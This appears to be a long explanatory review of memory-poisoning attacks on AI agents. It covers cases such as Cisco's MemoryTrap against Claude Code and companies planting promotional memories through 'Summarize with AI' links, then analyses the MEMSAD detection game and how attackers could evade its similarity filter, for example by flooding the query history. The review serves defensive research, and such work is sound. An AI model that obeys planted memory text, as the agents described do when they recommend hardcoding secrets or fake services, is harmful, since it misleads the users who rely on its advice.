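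He had reported the underlying trick more than a year earlier. According to Techzine, Google responded at the time by restricting links in Gemini's replies, which removed the known way to send data out, but it did not address the delayed use of tools. OpenAI had likewise acted against data theft in ChatGPT, but outside text could still change what either assistant remembered.

The attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve something more consequential. The Cisco researchers who discovered it call it MemoryTrap, and one of them uses the name in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article for the security non-profit OWASP. Claude Code kept its memory in text files on the user's computer and loaded the first 200 lines of these into its system prompt. In the demonstration, a user asks the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted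 source. The agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves the command and accepts a warning about trust.

The package manager npm lets a package run its own code during installation. Here that code overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changed Claude Code's settings to add the attacker's text to every prompt, and turned automatic memory back on if the user had disabled it. The poisoning therefore survived new sessions and restarts.

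Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to start every reply with a set phrase, and the agent followed it. They then planted text that presented insecure practices as project requirements. When they asked where to keep an API key (a secret code that gives a program access to an online service), the agent recommended putting it directly in the shared source code, advised against the usual safer places, and gave no warning.

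In version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped loading users' memories into the system prompt. This gives a poisoned memory less authority but doesn't prevent a script from overwriting the files. Anthropic told Cisco that it deliberately lets users, and any script running under their accounts, change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This position is partly reasonable, because malicious code with these permissions could steal the key or alter the program directly. But an attacker still gains from poisoning the memory, because the false notes remain after the user deletes the package and the bad advice appears to come from the agent.

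Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Idan Habler of Cisco, claims that one poisoned memory can spread to other users and to subagents (agents that handle part of a task for another agent). That could happen where agents share a memory store, but Cisco demonstrated only that the poisoning persisted across one user's projects and sessions.

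### A simulation reported as an attack

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's article for the security company Forcepoint, describes a corporate travel assistant that opens an attacker's page while looking up travel advice online. Text hidden from human readers names a fake service as the official provider of emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the fake service. The user doesn't have to open a suspicious link or approve anything.

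However, this attack is hypothetical. The accompanying proof of concept is a short Python program that uses fixed text patterns to choose what to remember from an invented page, and keywords to retrieve it. It contains no language model, so it can't test whether a real assistant would save the claim or later act on it. Faizan calls it "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". The demonstration didn't involve any vendor's product, so no vendor issued a fix.

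News coverage in August 2026 made the result sound better established. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* reported that Forcepoint had highlighted an example in which a travel assistant "was poisoned". The headline of TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* presented the scenario as a finding, though the article's summary correctly described a threat model. The scenario is still plausible, because the agents that Zang and colleagues tested often saved false claims from tool results and acted on them.

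### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence of attempts outside research comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

Many assistants accept links that contain a prompt, and clicking one opens the assistant with the prompt already entered. The companies placed such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and some links also arrived by email. The prompts combined a request to summarize the page with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory. One click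 is enough if the assistant runs the prompt automatically. The prompt arrives as the user's own message, so a safeguard that applies to outside documents, like Gemini's, wouldn't necessarily stop it.

Microsoft found that every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers. It traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, a package for adding these buttons to a website. CiteMET's promoters say it improves a site's chance of being cited in future AI answers. The prompt engineer behind CiteMET disputes the charge of manipulation. He told de Wet that he never meant the word "remember" to be coercive (*Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, 2026).

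Search Engine Land reports that hundreds of bloggers are experimenting with AI buttons, including some labelled "Remember this site". Readers can largely tell from that label what the button will do, but an offer of a summary gives them no reason to expect a lasting change to the assistant's memory.

Microsoft says that Copilot now filters known injection patterns and separates users' instructions from outside content. The company also says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It recommends checking an assistant's saved memories and deleting any that look unfamiliar. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but the report gives no success rates.

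A planted prompt harms a user only if someone clicks the link, the assistant saves the entry, and the entry changes a later recommendation that the user then follows. Microsoft counted attempts but none of these steps, so its figures can't be used to calculate an injection success rate. It published a screenshot of a saved memory, but The Decoder points out that the website in it is fictitious, so the screenshot illustrates Microsoft's own test and not a victim's experience. Microsoft's story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider is also hypothetical.

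The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mistakenly gives the number of companies as more than 50. The correct number is 31, and the larger figure is the number of prompts.

### How common the attacks are

Researchers don't always distinguish demonstrations from attempts to attack the public. Dash and colleagues, for example, list the Gemini and Bedrock attacks alongside Microsoft's report as real-world incidents, although Rehberger and Unit 42 carried out those attacks only on their own set-ups.

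In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said that memory poisoning was "not being broadly used by attackers just yet" and that mainly researchers had demonstrated it (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). Microsoft's count, published nine months earlier, is consistent with this if "attackers" means criminals or spies, because Microsoft found only ordinary businesses. But if the word includes anyone who tries to alter an assistant's memory without the user's knowledge, at least 31 companies already qualified by early 2026, and the technique was no longer confined to research.

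Microsoft's figures don't show whether that use is widespread. Microsoft doesn't say how many addresses the researchers reviewed, so the figures can't be turned into a rate. They also cover only links sent by email over two months, so they leave out buttons that never appeared in an email and text hidden in web pages and documents. On the other hand, the 50 distinct prompts may have appeared in far more than 50 links, because a company can put the same prompt behind every button on its site.

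More hostile attempts may also be harder to find. Microsoft advises security teams to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". This works for blunt promotional prompts but would miss a false statement of fact in a document. The lack of known criminal cases is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

At least one attempt looks more like the work of the attackers Kasabji had in mind. *ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 public skills for OpenClaw, which are add-ons that teach the agent new tasks, and classed 49 of them, about 2%, as likely malicious. Several of the examples it names steal card details, login credentials or cryptocurrency keys, and one fills the agent's memory with attacker-controlled content. That skill's presence in a public registry is evidence of an attempt, but not that anyone installed it or that it poisoned a user's agent.

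## Memory poisoning written as a Stackelberg game

*MEMSAD* models memory poisoning as a game between an attacker who plants memory entries and a defender who filters them. The game specifies what each side can choose and what it gains, so the defender can work out how strict a filter should be when the attacker will adapt to it.

### Moves and payoffs

The defender moves first and commits to a threshold detector. The detector gives each candidate entry c a score s(c) for how closely it resembles recent queries, and rejects the entry if s(c) is above a threshold τ. The defender chooses only τ, and a lower τ makes the filter stricter.

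The attacker moves second, knowing the rule, and submits a set P of up to n entries. Let P_τ be the entries in P that survive the filter. The defender's loss is

$$L(\tau,P)=\text{ASR-R}(P_\tau)+\lambda\,\text{FPR}(\tau).$$

The first term is the share of victim queries that retrieve at least one surviving poisoned entry. The second is the share of benign entries that the detector rejects, multiplied by a positive weight λ. The attacker's payoff is total success, ASR-T = ASR-R(P_τ) × ASR-A(P_τ). A rejected entry does not change this payoff.

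The attacker's best responses to τ are the sets

$$B(\tau)=\arg\max_{P\subseteq V_\alpha,\;|P|\le n}\;\text{ASR-R}(P_\tau)\cdot\text{ASR-A}(P_\tau),$$

where V_α contains the texts that the attacker is able to plant. The defender anticipates these responses and chooses

$$\tau^*\in\arg\min_{\tau}\;\max_{P\in B(\tau)} L(\tau,P).$$

As in the general definition of a Stackelberg game, the leader expects ties to go against them, hence the inner maximum.

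The weight λ is an exchange rate between the two kinds of harm. At λ = 2, rejecting a tenth of all benign entries is as bad as letting a poisoned entry reach a fifth of the victim queries. *MEMSAD* requires only that λ be positive. An earlier model of attack detection offers a way to set it. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, weight the false positive rate by

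$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{\text{fa}},$$

where p is the probability that the sender is an attacker and c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. Suppose one candidate entry in 1,000 is an attack. Suppose also that losing a benign entry costs 0.002, on a scale where a poisoned entry that reaches every victim query costs 1. The weight is then 999 × 0.002, or about 2. The rarer the attacks, the more a false alarm counts, because the detector screens more benign entries for each attack.

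The access model determines V_α. With write access, the attacker can plant any text. With query access, V_α contains only the entries the agent itself would store in response to an ordinary user's queries. With single-interaction access, the attacker has one entry, whose content is fixed in advance. The attacker then has nothing to choose, so the game becomes an ordinary optimisation problem for the defender.

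*MEMSAD* formulates the game for an attacker with write access, as the worst case. Restricting the texts an attacker can choose from cannot raise the attacker's highest payoff. So if ASR-A is constant, a threshold that limits the loss against an attacker with write access limits it at least as well against a weaker attacker with the same number of entries. However, the threshold may be stricter than the weaker attacker warrants, in which case the defender loses more benign entries than necessary.

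A fourth attacker, who can only publish a web page and wait, could be added in the same way. V_α would then contain the entries that the agent writes after reading the page, a set that is hard to describe because the agent may rewrite what it reads. Zang and colleagues assume that such an attacker knows the subject of later requests but not their exact wording. The attacker in *MEMSAD*'s game knows more and chooses entries for the victim queries themselves.

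### Payload invariance

The defender's loss depends only on whether the agent retrieves the planted entries, but the attacker's payoff also depends on whether the agent acts on them. To predict the attacker's choice, the defender would need to know how likely the agent is to act on each text the attacker might plant. *MEMSAD* avoids this by assuming payload invariance, which means that ASR-A depends on the trigger and payload in the entries, not on where the attacker places those entries in embedding space.

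Under this assumption, ASR-A is a constant, a, and the attacker's payoff is a × ASR-R. If a is above zero, the attacker maximises this payoff by maximising ASR-R alone. The defender can then predict the attacker's choice without knowing the value of a.

The assumption also makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. As written, the payoffs don't add up to zero, because the defender loses from false positives and the attacker gains nothing from them. But two changes to the attacker's payoff remove the difference without affecting any of the attacker's choices:

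1. Divide the payoff by a. This only changes the unit, and leaves ASR-R(P_τ).
2. Add λ FPR(τ). The attacker can't influence this amount, which depends only on the defender's threshold, so adding it raises the payoff of every possible attack equally.

The attacker's payoff now equals the defender's loss, ASR-R(P_τ) + λ FPR(τ). Dritsoula and colleagues also analyse their own game through a zero-sum equivalent. They call two games best-response equivalent if each player has the same best responses in both, whatever the other player does. The new payoff is a device for calculating what the attacker will do, and doesn't imply that an attacker wants legitimate entries rejected.

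One benefit is that the defender no longer has to worry about ties between the follower's best responses, which can matter a great deal in other Stackelberg games. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives this example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
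| Leader plays bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both moved at once, the leader would play top, which always gives it 1 more than bottom, and the follower would play left, so each would get 1. If the leader instead commits to playing bottom with a probability slightly above one half, the follower prefers right, and the leader gets almost 2.5 on average. At exactly one half, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets an average of 2.5 if the follower plays right but only 0.5 if the follower plays left.

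Most of the security literature assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which gives a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The weak version assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader, as *MEMSAD* does with its inner maximum. This assumption is more cautious, but a weak equilibrium may not exist. In the example, the leader's payoff rises towards 2.5 as the probability of bottom falls towards one half, then drops to 0.5 at one half. For every probability above one half, another slightly closer to one half gives a higher payoff, so the leader has no best choice.

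The usual defence of the optimistic assumption is that the leader can change its probabilities very slightly to make the follower strictly prefer the action the leader wants. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that this can fail when guards have to follow set schedules. In their example, the strong equilibrium gives the defender a payoff of −1/3 under the optimistic assumption. Small changes to that strategy achieve no better than about −2/3, while a quite different strategy gets close to −1/2. They add that ties are common in security games because an efficient defence tends to leave several targets equally attractive to the attacker.

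With payload invariance and a above zero, the way the attacker breaks ties doesn't affect the defender's loss in the memory game. Two attacks that are equally good for the attacker have the same ASR-R, and the attacker's choice doesn't affect the false positive rate. Without payload invariance, ties can matter. Suppose the attacker can choose between two texts. Half of the victim queries retrieve the first, and the agent acts on it in 80% of those cases. All of the queries retrieve the second, and the agent acts on it in 40% of cases. Total success is 0.40 for both, but the retrieval part of the defender's loss is 0.5 for the first and 1.0 for the second.

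The case where a is zero can occur in practice, since *MEMSAD* measured an ASR-A of zero for MINJA and InjecMEM on GPT-4o-mini. Every attack then has a payoff of zero, so every attack is a best response. Using the inner maximum means assuming that the attacker still plants the text that the most queries retrieve, even though the agent would ignore it.

### How far the assumption holds

*MEMSAD* states that all three attacks it studies satisfy payload invariance. It argues that AgentPoison fixes its trigger before the optimisation, MINJA injects the same directive whatever the query, and InjecMEM has a single static payload. The claim about AgentPoison is hard to reconcile with the method of Chen and colleagues, in which the attacker optimises the trigger itself, subject to the condition that the agent is likely enough to take the harmful action. The claim about MINJA overlooks Dong and colleagues'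 point that an agent imitates malicious records more reliably when it sees several. How many it sees depends on where the records lie in embedding space. InjecMEM fits the assumption best, because its attacker can rewrite the part that attracts queries without changing the command.

A related problem is that the formula for B(τ) lets an attacker with write access choose any text. The text most similar to a query is a copy of that query, which contains no false claim and would do no harm when retrieved. Ranking texts by retrieval alone therefore makes sense only if they all carry the payload.

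*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), a paper on repairing poisoned memories, includes this restriction in its description of existing attacks. Its attacker solves

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\cos(E(q),E(\text{key}))\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{LLM}(q,M_{\text{top }k})=a_m,$$

where q is a targeted query, the key is the part of the poisoned entry that the agent searches by, and a_m is the harmful action. The condition excludes any entry that doesn't produce the action once it is among the k retrieved. All the remaining entries work when retrieved, so the attacker only has to compare how well they match the queries. This gives *MEMSAD*'s simplification a sounder basis, but over a smaller set of texts.

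Other attackers may choose a text that fewer queries retrieve if the agent follows it more often. PipePoison, the method of Zang and colleagues, can do this because it multiplies each draft's scores for writing, retrieval and use. Suppose the agent acted on the second of the two tied texts only 30% of the time. Total success would be 0.30 for the second text and 0.40 for the first, so the attacker would plant the first. A defender relying on payload invariance would expect the second, and might reject many benign entries to block a text that this attacker would not plant.

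### A worked example

An invented example with one injected entry (n = 1) shows how the defender chooses τ. Five benign entries have scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. The attacker can choose among three texts that carry the same payload:

| Text | Score | Victim queries that retrieve it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 20% |
| B | 0.55 | 50% |
| C | 0.70 | 100% |

Texts with higher scores are retrieved for more queries, because the score and the retrieval system both measure similarity to queries. The attacker therefore plants the highest-scoring text that gets through the filter, or C if there is no filter.

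| Threshold | FPR | Attacker plants | ASR-R | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 ≤ τ < 0.45 | 0.4 | nothing that survives | 0 | **0.20** | 0.80 |
| 0.45 ≤ τ < 0.50 | 0.4 | A | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 ≤ τ < 0.55 | 0.2 | A | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 ≤ τ < 0.60 | 0.2 | B | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 ≤ τ < 0.70 | 0 | B | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| τ ≥ 0.70 | 0 | C | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

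Thresholds below 0.40 only add false positives, since 0.40 already blocks all three texts. At λ = 0.5, the best choice is any τ from 0.40 up to but not including 0.45. This blocks every attack but also two of the five benign entries, for a loss of 0.20. At λ = 2, the same choice would give a loss of 0.80. The defender does better with a τ from 0.60 up to but not including 0.70, which keeps all the benign entries but lets text B through, for a loss of 0.50. For λ between 1 and 1.5, a threshold of 0.50 is best.

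At τ = 0.60, the attacker knows the rule and sends B, so the filter never catches an attack and its measured true positive rate would be zero. It still halves the damage, because without it the attacker would send C and reach every victim query. A detection rate measured on attacks that don't adapt can therefore be a poor guide to how much a filter reduces the damage from attacks that do.

The access model can change the best threshold. Suppose a single-interaction attacker has only text B. At λ = 2, a threshold of 0.50 would block the attack but also one benign entry in five, for a loss of 0.40. Against an attacker who can choose among all three texts, the same threshold gives a loss of 0.60, because the attacker switches to A.

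The action rate matters too, even though payload invariance removes it from the attacker's decision. *MEMSAD*'s loss counts every retrieval of a poisoned entry, including those that the agent ignores. A defender who cares only about harmful actions would instead minimise

$$a\cdot\text{ASR-R}(P_\tau)+\mu\,\text{FPR}(\tau),$$

where μ is the weight on false positives. Dividing by a turns this into the original loss with λ = μ/a. For AgentPoison, the values of a in *MEMSAD* include 0.68, projected from the original publication, and 0.20, measured on GPT-4o-mini when it answered in plain text. If μ is 0.4, the projected value gives λ ≈ 0.59 and the plain-text value gives λ = 2. In the example, the best threshold is 0.40 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. The defender doesn't need a to predict what the attacker will plant, but does need it to decide how much to sacrifice to keep the attack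 out.

### Drawing the threshold at random

*MEMSAD*'s defender has to pick one threshold, but a defender who draws it at random can sometimes do better, as the guard of the two storerooms did. For example, with λ = 2 again, the defender sets τ to 0.60 with probability 0.4 and to 0.50 with probability 0.6. The attacker knows these probabilities but not which threshold was drawn.

Text A passes at either threshold, so its expected retrieval is 0.2. Text B passes only at 0.60, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Text C never passes. The attacker can't get more than 0.2 with any of them. The expected false positive rate is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the expected loss is

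$$0.2+2\times 0.12=0.44,$$

compared with 0.50 for the best fixed threshold.

No other random mixture of thresholds can guarantee the defender a loss below 0.44. Suppose the attacker sends A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The defender's loss is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.44 at a threshold of 0.50 and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44 at a threshold of 0.60. Every other threshold gives a loss at least as large. Since no single threshold gives a loss below 0.44 against this attacker, no random mixture of them can either.

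In this example, a random draw beats the best fixed threshold only when λ is between about 0.71 and 2.5. Below that range, the defender should block everything. At λ = 0.5, for instance, the defender should set τ to 0.40, since the 60:40 draw would raise the loss from 0.20 to 0.26. Above the range, false positives add so much to the loss that the defender should avoid them entirely.

The defender also gains nothing from moving first, unlike the leading firm in von Stackelberg's market. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in finite two-player zero-sum games, the strong Stackelberg solution and the Nash equilibrium, where both sides choose at once, give the same answer. A defender who can randomise expects to lose 0.44 in either case, so revealing the odds does no harm. Committing to one visible threshold raises the expected loss to 0.50.

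Earlier work on attack detection by Dritsoula and colleagues also finds that the defender must randomise, and should do so among simple classifiers that apply a threshold to the attacker's reward. The attacker should mostly imitate normal behaviour, but only the kinds that bring the highest reward. These results don't carry over directly to a filter on memory writes, because their attacker keeps the reward even when detected, like someone who has already profited from a malicious app before the store removes it. They say their model doesn't fit spam filtering, where a blocked message achieves nothing, and a rejected memory entry is similar.

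*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) describes a related method. The defender draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1, and flags an input if an attacker would still gain at least a threshold amount from it when it is detected with probability t. In the worked example, with a threshold of 0.2, the rule flags text B when 0.5 × (1 − t) is at least 0.2, which means t is at most 0.6. It therefore flags B 60% of the time, as the optimal draw does. It practically never flags A, because the attacker can't gain more than 0.2 from A even if it always gets through.

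Kim and colleagues similarly argue for randomness in checking training data. They say that fixed filters in effect encourage attackers to design inputs that fall just below the detection threshold, and that even a limited leak can let an attacker exploit a predictable rule.

### When a random threshold stops helping

The benefit depends on keeping the drawn threshold secret. An attacker who learns it before choosing a text sends B when the threshold is 0.60 and A when it is 0.50. Expected retrieval then rises to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the loss rises to 0.56, which is worse than with a fixed threshold. Zhu observes that, in practice, followers more often see the action a leader takes than the probabilities used to choose it. An attacker who can query the agent could learn the threshold by submitting a harmless text with a score of 0.55 and asking about it later.

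The draw also loses its value if the attacker can submit more than one entry. Suppose n = 2, the queries that retrieve A are among those that retrieve B, and the attacker submits both texts. If the threshold is 0.60, both pass and half of the victim queries retrieve poison. If it is 0.50, only A passes and a fifth of them do. The attacker again achieves 0.32 on average, this time without knowing the threshold, so the loss is again 0.56. Other odds don't help, because the attacker can send the same pair whatever the defender draws. The expected loss is then an average of the losses at fixed thresholds, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them, which is 0.50.

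If the defender draws a new threshold for each entry, the attacker can't find it by probing but gains from submitting the same entry more than once. With two copies of B, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, which again gives an expected retrieval of 0.32.

More generally, an extra poisoned entry never lowers ASR-R, and *MEMSAD*'s game has no penalty for rejected entries. An attacker with enough entries can therefore submit every useful text without needing to know which ones the filter will accept. *MEMSAD*'s tests give attackers five to fifteen entries, so secrecy might not help the defender much there. It would help more if rejections had consequences, for example if the operator suspended an account after the first one. Dritsoula and colleagues include a penalty for detection in their attacker's payoff, but *MEMSAD* doesn't.

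### Does an equilibrium exist?

*MEMSAD*'s Proposition 20 states that the game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the attacker has a best response to every threshold the defender could choose, and the defender chooses a threshold that is best given those responses. The proposition covers thresholds of the form τ = μ̂ + κσ̂, where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of known benign scores and κ lies between a fixed minimum and maximum.

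The proof starts from the fact that the range of κ is compact, which here means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. It then gives an argument that the defender's objective is upper semicontinuous, meaning that the function may jump but takes the higher value at the jump. Finally, it applies the extreme value theorem to conclude that some κ minimises the objective.

What follows is an independent check of this proof, not a published result. It finds three problems.

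The first is that the objective in the proof leaves out λ FPR. Without that term, the smallest permitted κ is always a minimiser, because a lower threshold never lets more poison through. The proof therefore doesn't address the trade-off between attacks and false positives, which is the reason for using a game.

The second problem is that the proof computes ASR-R over all the entries the attacker submits, instead of only those that survive. In the worked example with n = 2 and τ = 0.50, the attacker can submit A together with C. This is a best response because A passes and adding C doesn't lower the attacker's payoff. The proof's formula would give an ASR-R of 1.0, since every query would retrieve C if it were in the store. But C isn't in the store, so the true value is 0.2.

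The third problem would remain even if the first two were corrected. An upper semicontinuous function on a compact set always has a maximum, but it may not have a minimum. Lower semicontinuity, where the function takes the lower value at each jump, would guarantee a minimum.

Whether this matters depends on how one measures false positives. If there are finitely many victim queries and benign test entries, the loss can take only finitely many values, so it has a minimum. For example, with 100 queries and 1,000 benign entries, ASR-R can take only 101 values and FPR only 1,001, so the loss can take at most 101 × 1,001 = 101,101 values. Under payload invariance, the attacker has a best response for the same reason, so an equilibrium exists even without continuity.

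The conclusion can fail if benign scores vary continuously. Suppose they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that FPR = 1 − τ, and let λ be 0.5. The attacker has one text, which has a score of 0.70, and every victim query retrieves it.

| Threshold τ | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.699 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.301 | 0.30 |
| ASR-R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.1505 | 1.15 |

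As τ rises towards 0.70, the detector rejects fewer benign entries and the loss falls towards 0.15. At 0.70, the text no longer scores above the threshold, so it passes and the loss jumps to 1.15. The defender can get as close to 0.15 as desired but can't reach it, so the loss in this example has no minimum even though it is upper semicontinuous, as the proof requires. The worked example avoids the problem because its benign scores have gaps between them. Any threshold from 0.40 up to 0.45 rejects the same two benign entries, so the defender has no reason to raise the threshold closer to the text's score of 0.45.

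This can be fixed by having the detector reject entries that score τ or more, instead of only those that score above τ. A threshold of 0.70 then blocks the text, and the defender achieves exactly 0.15. In practice the difference hardly matters, because a threshold very close to the limit is nearly as good and computers store scores with finite precision.

Proving that an equilibrium exists also doesn't identify it. *MEMSAD* recommends κ = 2.0 based on tests against its three attacks, without solving the game for a stated λ. After the proof, it calls a combination of three detectors the defender's "ideal equilibrium" because the combination reduced ASR-R to zero against all three attacks. But the proposition covers only a single threshold on one score, so it doesn't apply to this combination. The attacks also weren't best responses to the combination, because they came before it and didn't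 adapt. In the worked example, a defender who tested a threshold of 0.60 only against text C would also measure zero retrieval and zero false positives, but an attacker who knew the threshold would send text B and reach half of the victim queries.

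## A similarity detector derived from the game, and its limits

Under payload invariance, the attacker's best response is to plant texts that as many victim queries as possible will retrieve, so the embeddings of these texts lie close to those of the queries. The detector proposed in *MEMSAD*, also called MEMSAD, therefore compares each new entry with the agent's recent queries and rejects it if it is unusually similar to them.

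The paper is a preprint by a single author, Ishrith Gowda of the University of California, Berkeley, and most of its tests use synthetic memory entries. It claims good detection rates and mathematical guarantees, but several of the guarantees fail when checked. Calculations marked below as independent are such checks, not published results.

### Scoring and calibration

The detector keeps a history H of recent queries and drops the oldest ones when it is full. Its basic score for a candidate entry c is the similarity to the closest query in the history:

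$$s_{\max}(c)=\max_{q\in H}\cos(E(c),E(q)).$$

The deployed version averages this with the mean similarity to all the queries:

$$s_{\text{comb}}(c)=\tfrac12\,s_{\max}(c)+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{q\in H}\cos(E(c),E(q)).$$

The maximum is meant to catch an entry aimed at one query, and the mean is meant to catch an entry that is moderately similar to many queries.

To calibrate the detector, the defender scores N entries known to be benign and computes the mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂ of their scores. The detector then rejects any candidate that scores above μ̂ + κσ̂. The main tests use N = 50 and κ = 2.

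Suppose five benign entries score 0.34, 0.37, 0.40, 0.43 and 0.46. Their mean is 0.40 and their standard deviation about 0.047, so the threshold is about 0.495. A candidate with a similarity of 0.78 to its closest query and 0.30 on average scores 0.54, and the detector rejects it. If its closest similarity were 0.60, it would score 0.45 and enter the store.

The check doesn't call a language model, and with 20 queries in the history it took 0.8 milliseconds per entry on an Apple computer.

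### What gradient coupling proves

The paper's central theorem says that an attacker can't lower the detector's score by small changes without also lowering the similarity that gets the entry retrieved. Let e be the candidate's embedding and v the embedding of the closest query in the history, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is

$$R(e)=e\cdot v.$$

An attacker who edits the text moves e by a small step δ. Because e has to keep its length of 1, only movement at right angles to e counts. The gradient of R, which is the direction in which R rises fastest, is therefore v with its component along e removed:

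$$\nabla R=v-(e\cdot v)\,e.$$

Now let the detector's score be D = g(R), where g is any function with a positive slope. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla D=g'(R)\,\nabla R.$$

Since g′(R) is positive, ∇D and ∇R point the same way, so δ·∇D is negative exactly when δ·∇R is. A small step δ that lowers the score therefore also lowers the similarity to v. For s_max, where g(R) = R, both fall by the same amount.

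The theorem's converse claim is that an attacker can evade any score that doesn't rise with R. If a score sometimes falls while R rises, some embedding has a higher R but a lower score than another. The proof then sets the retrieval and detection thresholds to fit those two embeddings. This shows that evasion is possible at some pair of thresholds, but not that it is possible at the ones a particular system uses.

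An independent argument gives a simpler and stronger result for s_max, without gradients. A maximum is at least as large as each of the values it is taken over. If the detector accepts an entry at threshold τ, then

$$\cos(E(c),E(q))\le\tau\quad\text{for every } q\in H.$$

This holds for any text, whether the attacker reached it by small steps or by swapping whole words.

The detector caps an entry's similarity, but the entry can still be retrieved. Lowering its score worsens its retrieval rank only if another entry overtakes it, although *MEMSAD* says the rank necessarily worsens. An attacker who reduces a similarity from 0.78 to 0.48 still comes first if the best benign entry has 0.45. The detector can help the attacker, because it applies the same cap to benign entries. If every entry in the store passed the filter with the same history and threshold, none has a similarity above τ to any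 past query, and an attacker's entry just below τ outranks almost all of them. In the invented game, text B scored just low enough to pass and still reached half of the victim queries.

### The victim's query has to be in the history

The coupling concerns queries the detector has already seen, but the attacker cares about future ones. If the two differ, an attacker can lower the score and improve retrieval at once. Suppose the only past query has the embedding (1, 0) and the future victim query has (0, 1). An entry at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 and has similarity 0.6 to the victim query. Moving it to (0.6, 0.8) lowers the score to 0.6 and raises the similarity to 0.8.

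AgentPoison is designed to exploit this difference. Its trigger places the victim's queries and the planted entries close together, far from ordinary queries. The detector caught none of AgentPoison's entries at any κ from 1 to 3 when the history contained ordinary queries. With triggered queries in the history instead, it caught every planted entry at κ = 2, with no false positives in the main test. The same happened with all six text encoders the paper tried, though one also produced false positives.

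A defender can calibrate this way in advance only by knowing the trigger, and could then search the store for it directly. In a live system, the history would eventually include triggered queries, because the victim sends them. But by then the poisoned entry is usually already in the store, and the detector checks entries only when the agent writes them. Rescanning old entries against newer queries might catch some of them, but the paper doesn't test this. The MemPoison attack by Wang and colleagues also keeps its triggered texts away from benign clusters, so a detector using a history of ordinary queries would probably miss it as well.

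An attacker who can send queries to a shared agent can also influence the history. *MEMSAD* acknowledges that its guarantee fails if a colluding user does this. If the history holds 20 queries, as in the timing test, 20 irrelevant questions would push out every query that the poisoned entry resembles.

A longer history is harder to flood but goes out of date. The paper works out the best length for the case where typical scores drift slowly. Estimation error shrinks in proportion to $\sigma/\sqrt m$ for a history of m queries, while the error from outdated queries grows in proportion to mΔ, where Δ is the drift per step. Setting the two equal gives

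$$m^*\approx\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2/3},$$

up to a constant factor. With σ = 0.043 and an invented drift of 0.0001 per query, m* is about 57. A sudden flood of queries from an attacker is not slow drift, so the formula doesn't cover it.

### The deployed score loses the coupling

The detector that the paper actually recommends uses s_comb, which is not a function of R alone. Corollary 17 claims that a weaker form of coupling survives, in which any small change that lowers s_comb still lowers s_max. The proof assumes that the gradient of the mean similarity doesn't point too strongly against the gradient of the maximum. It then shows that

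$$\nabla s_{\text{comb}}\cdot\nabla s_{\max}>0.$$

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a positive product means only that the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. Unless they are exactly parallel, some small steps increase one quantity and decrease the other. An independent counterexample needs only two queries and three coordinates. The victim query is (0.8, 0, 0.6), and another query in the history is (0, 0.96, 0.28). The attacker moves an entry from (0, 0, 1) to (1/9, −4/9, 8/9).

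| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the victim query (s_max) | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Similarity to the other query | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| Mean similarity | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Combined score | 0.52 | 0.42 |

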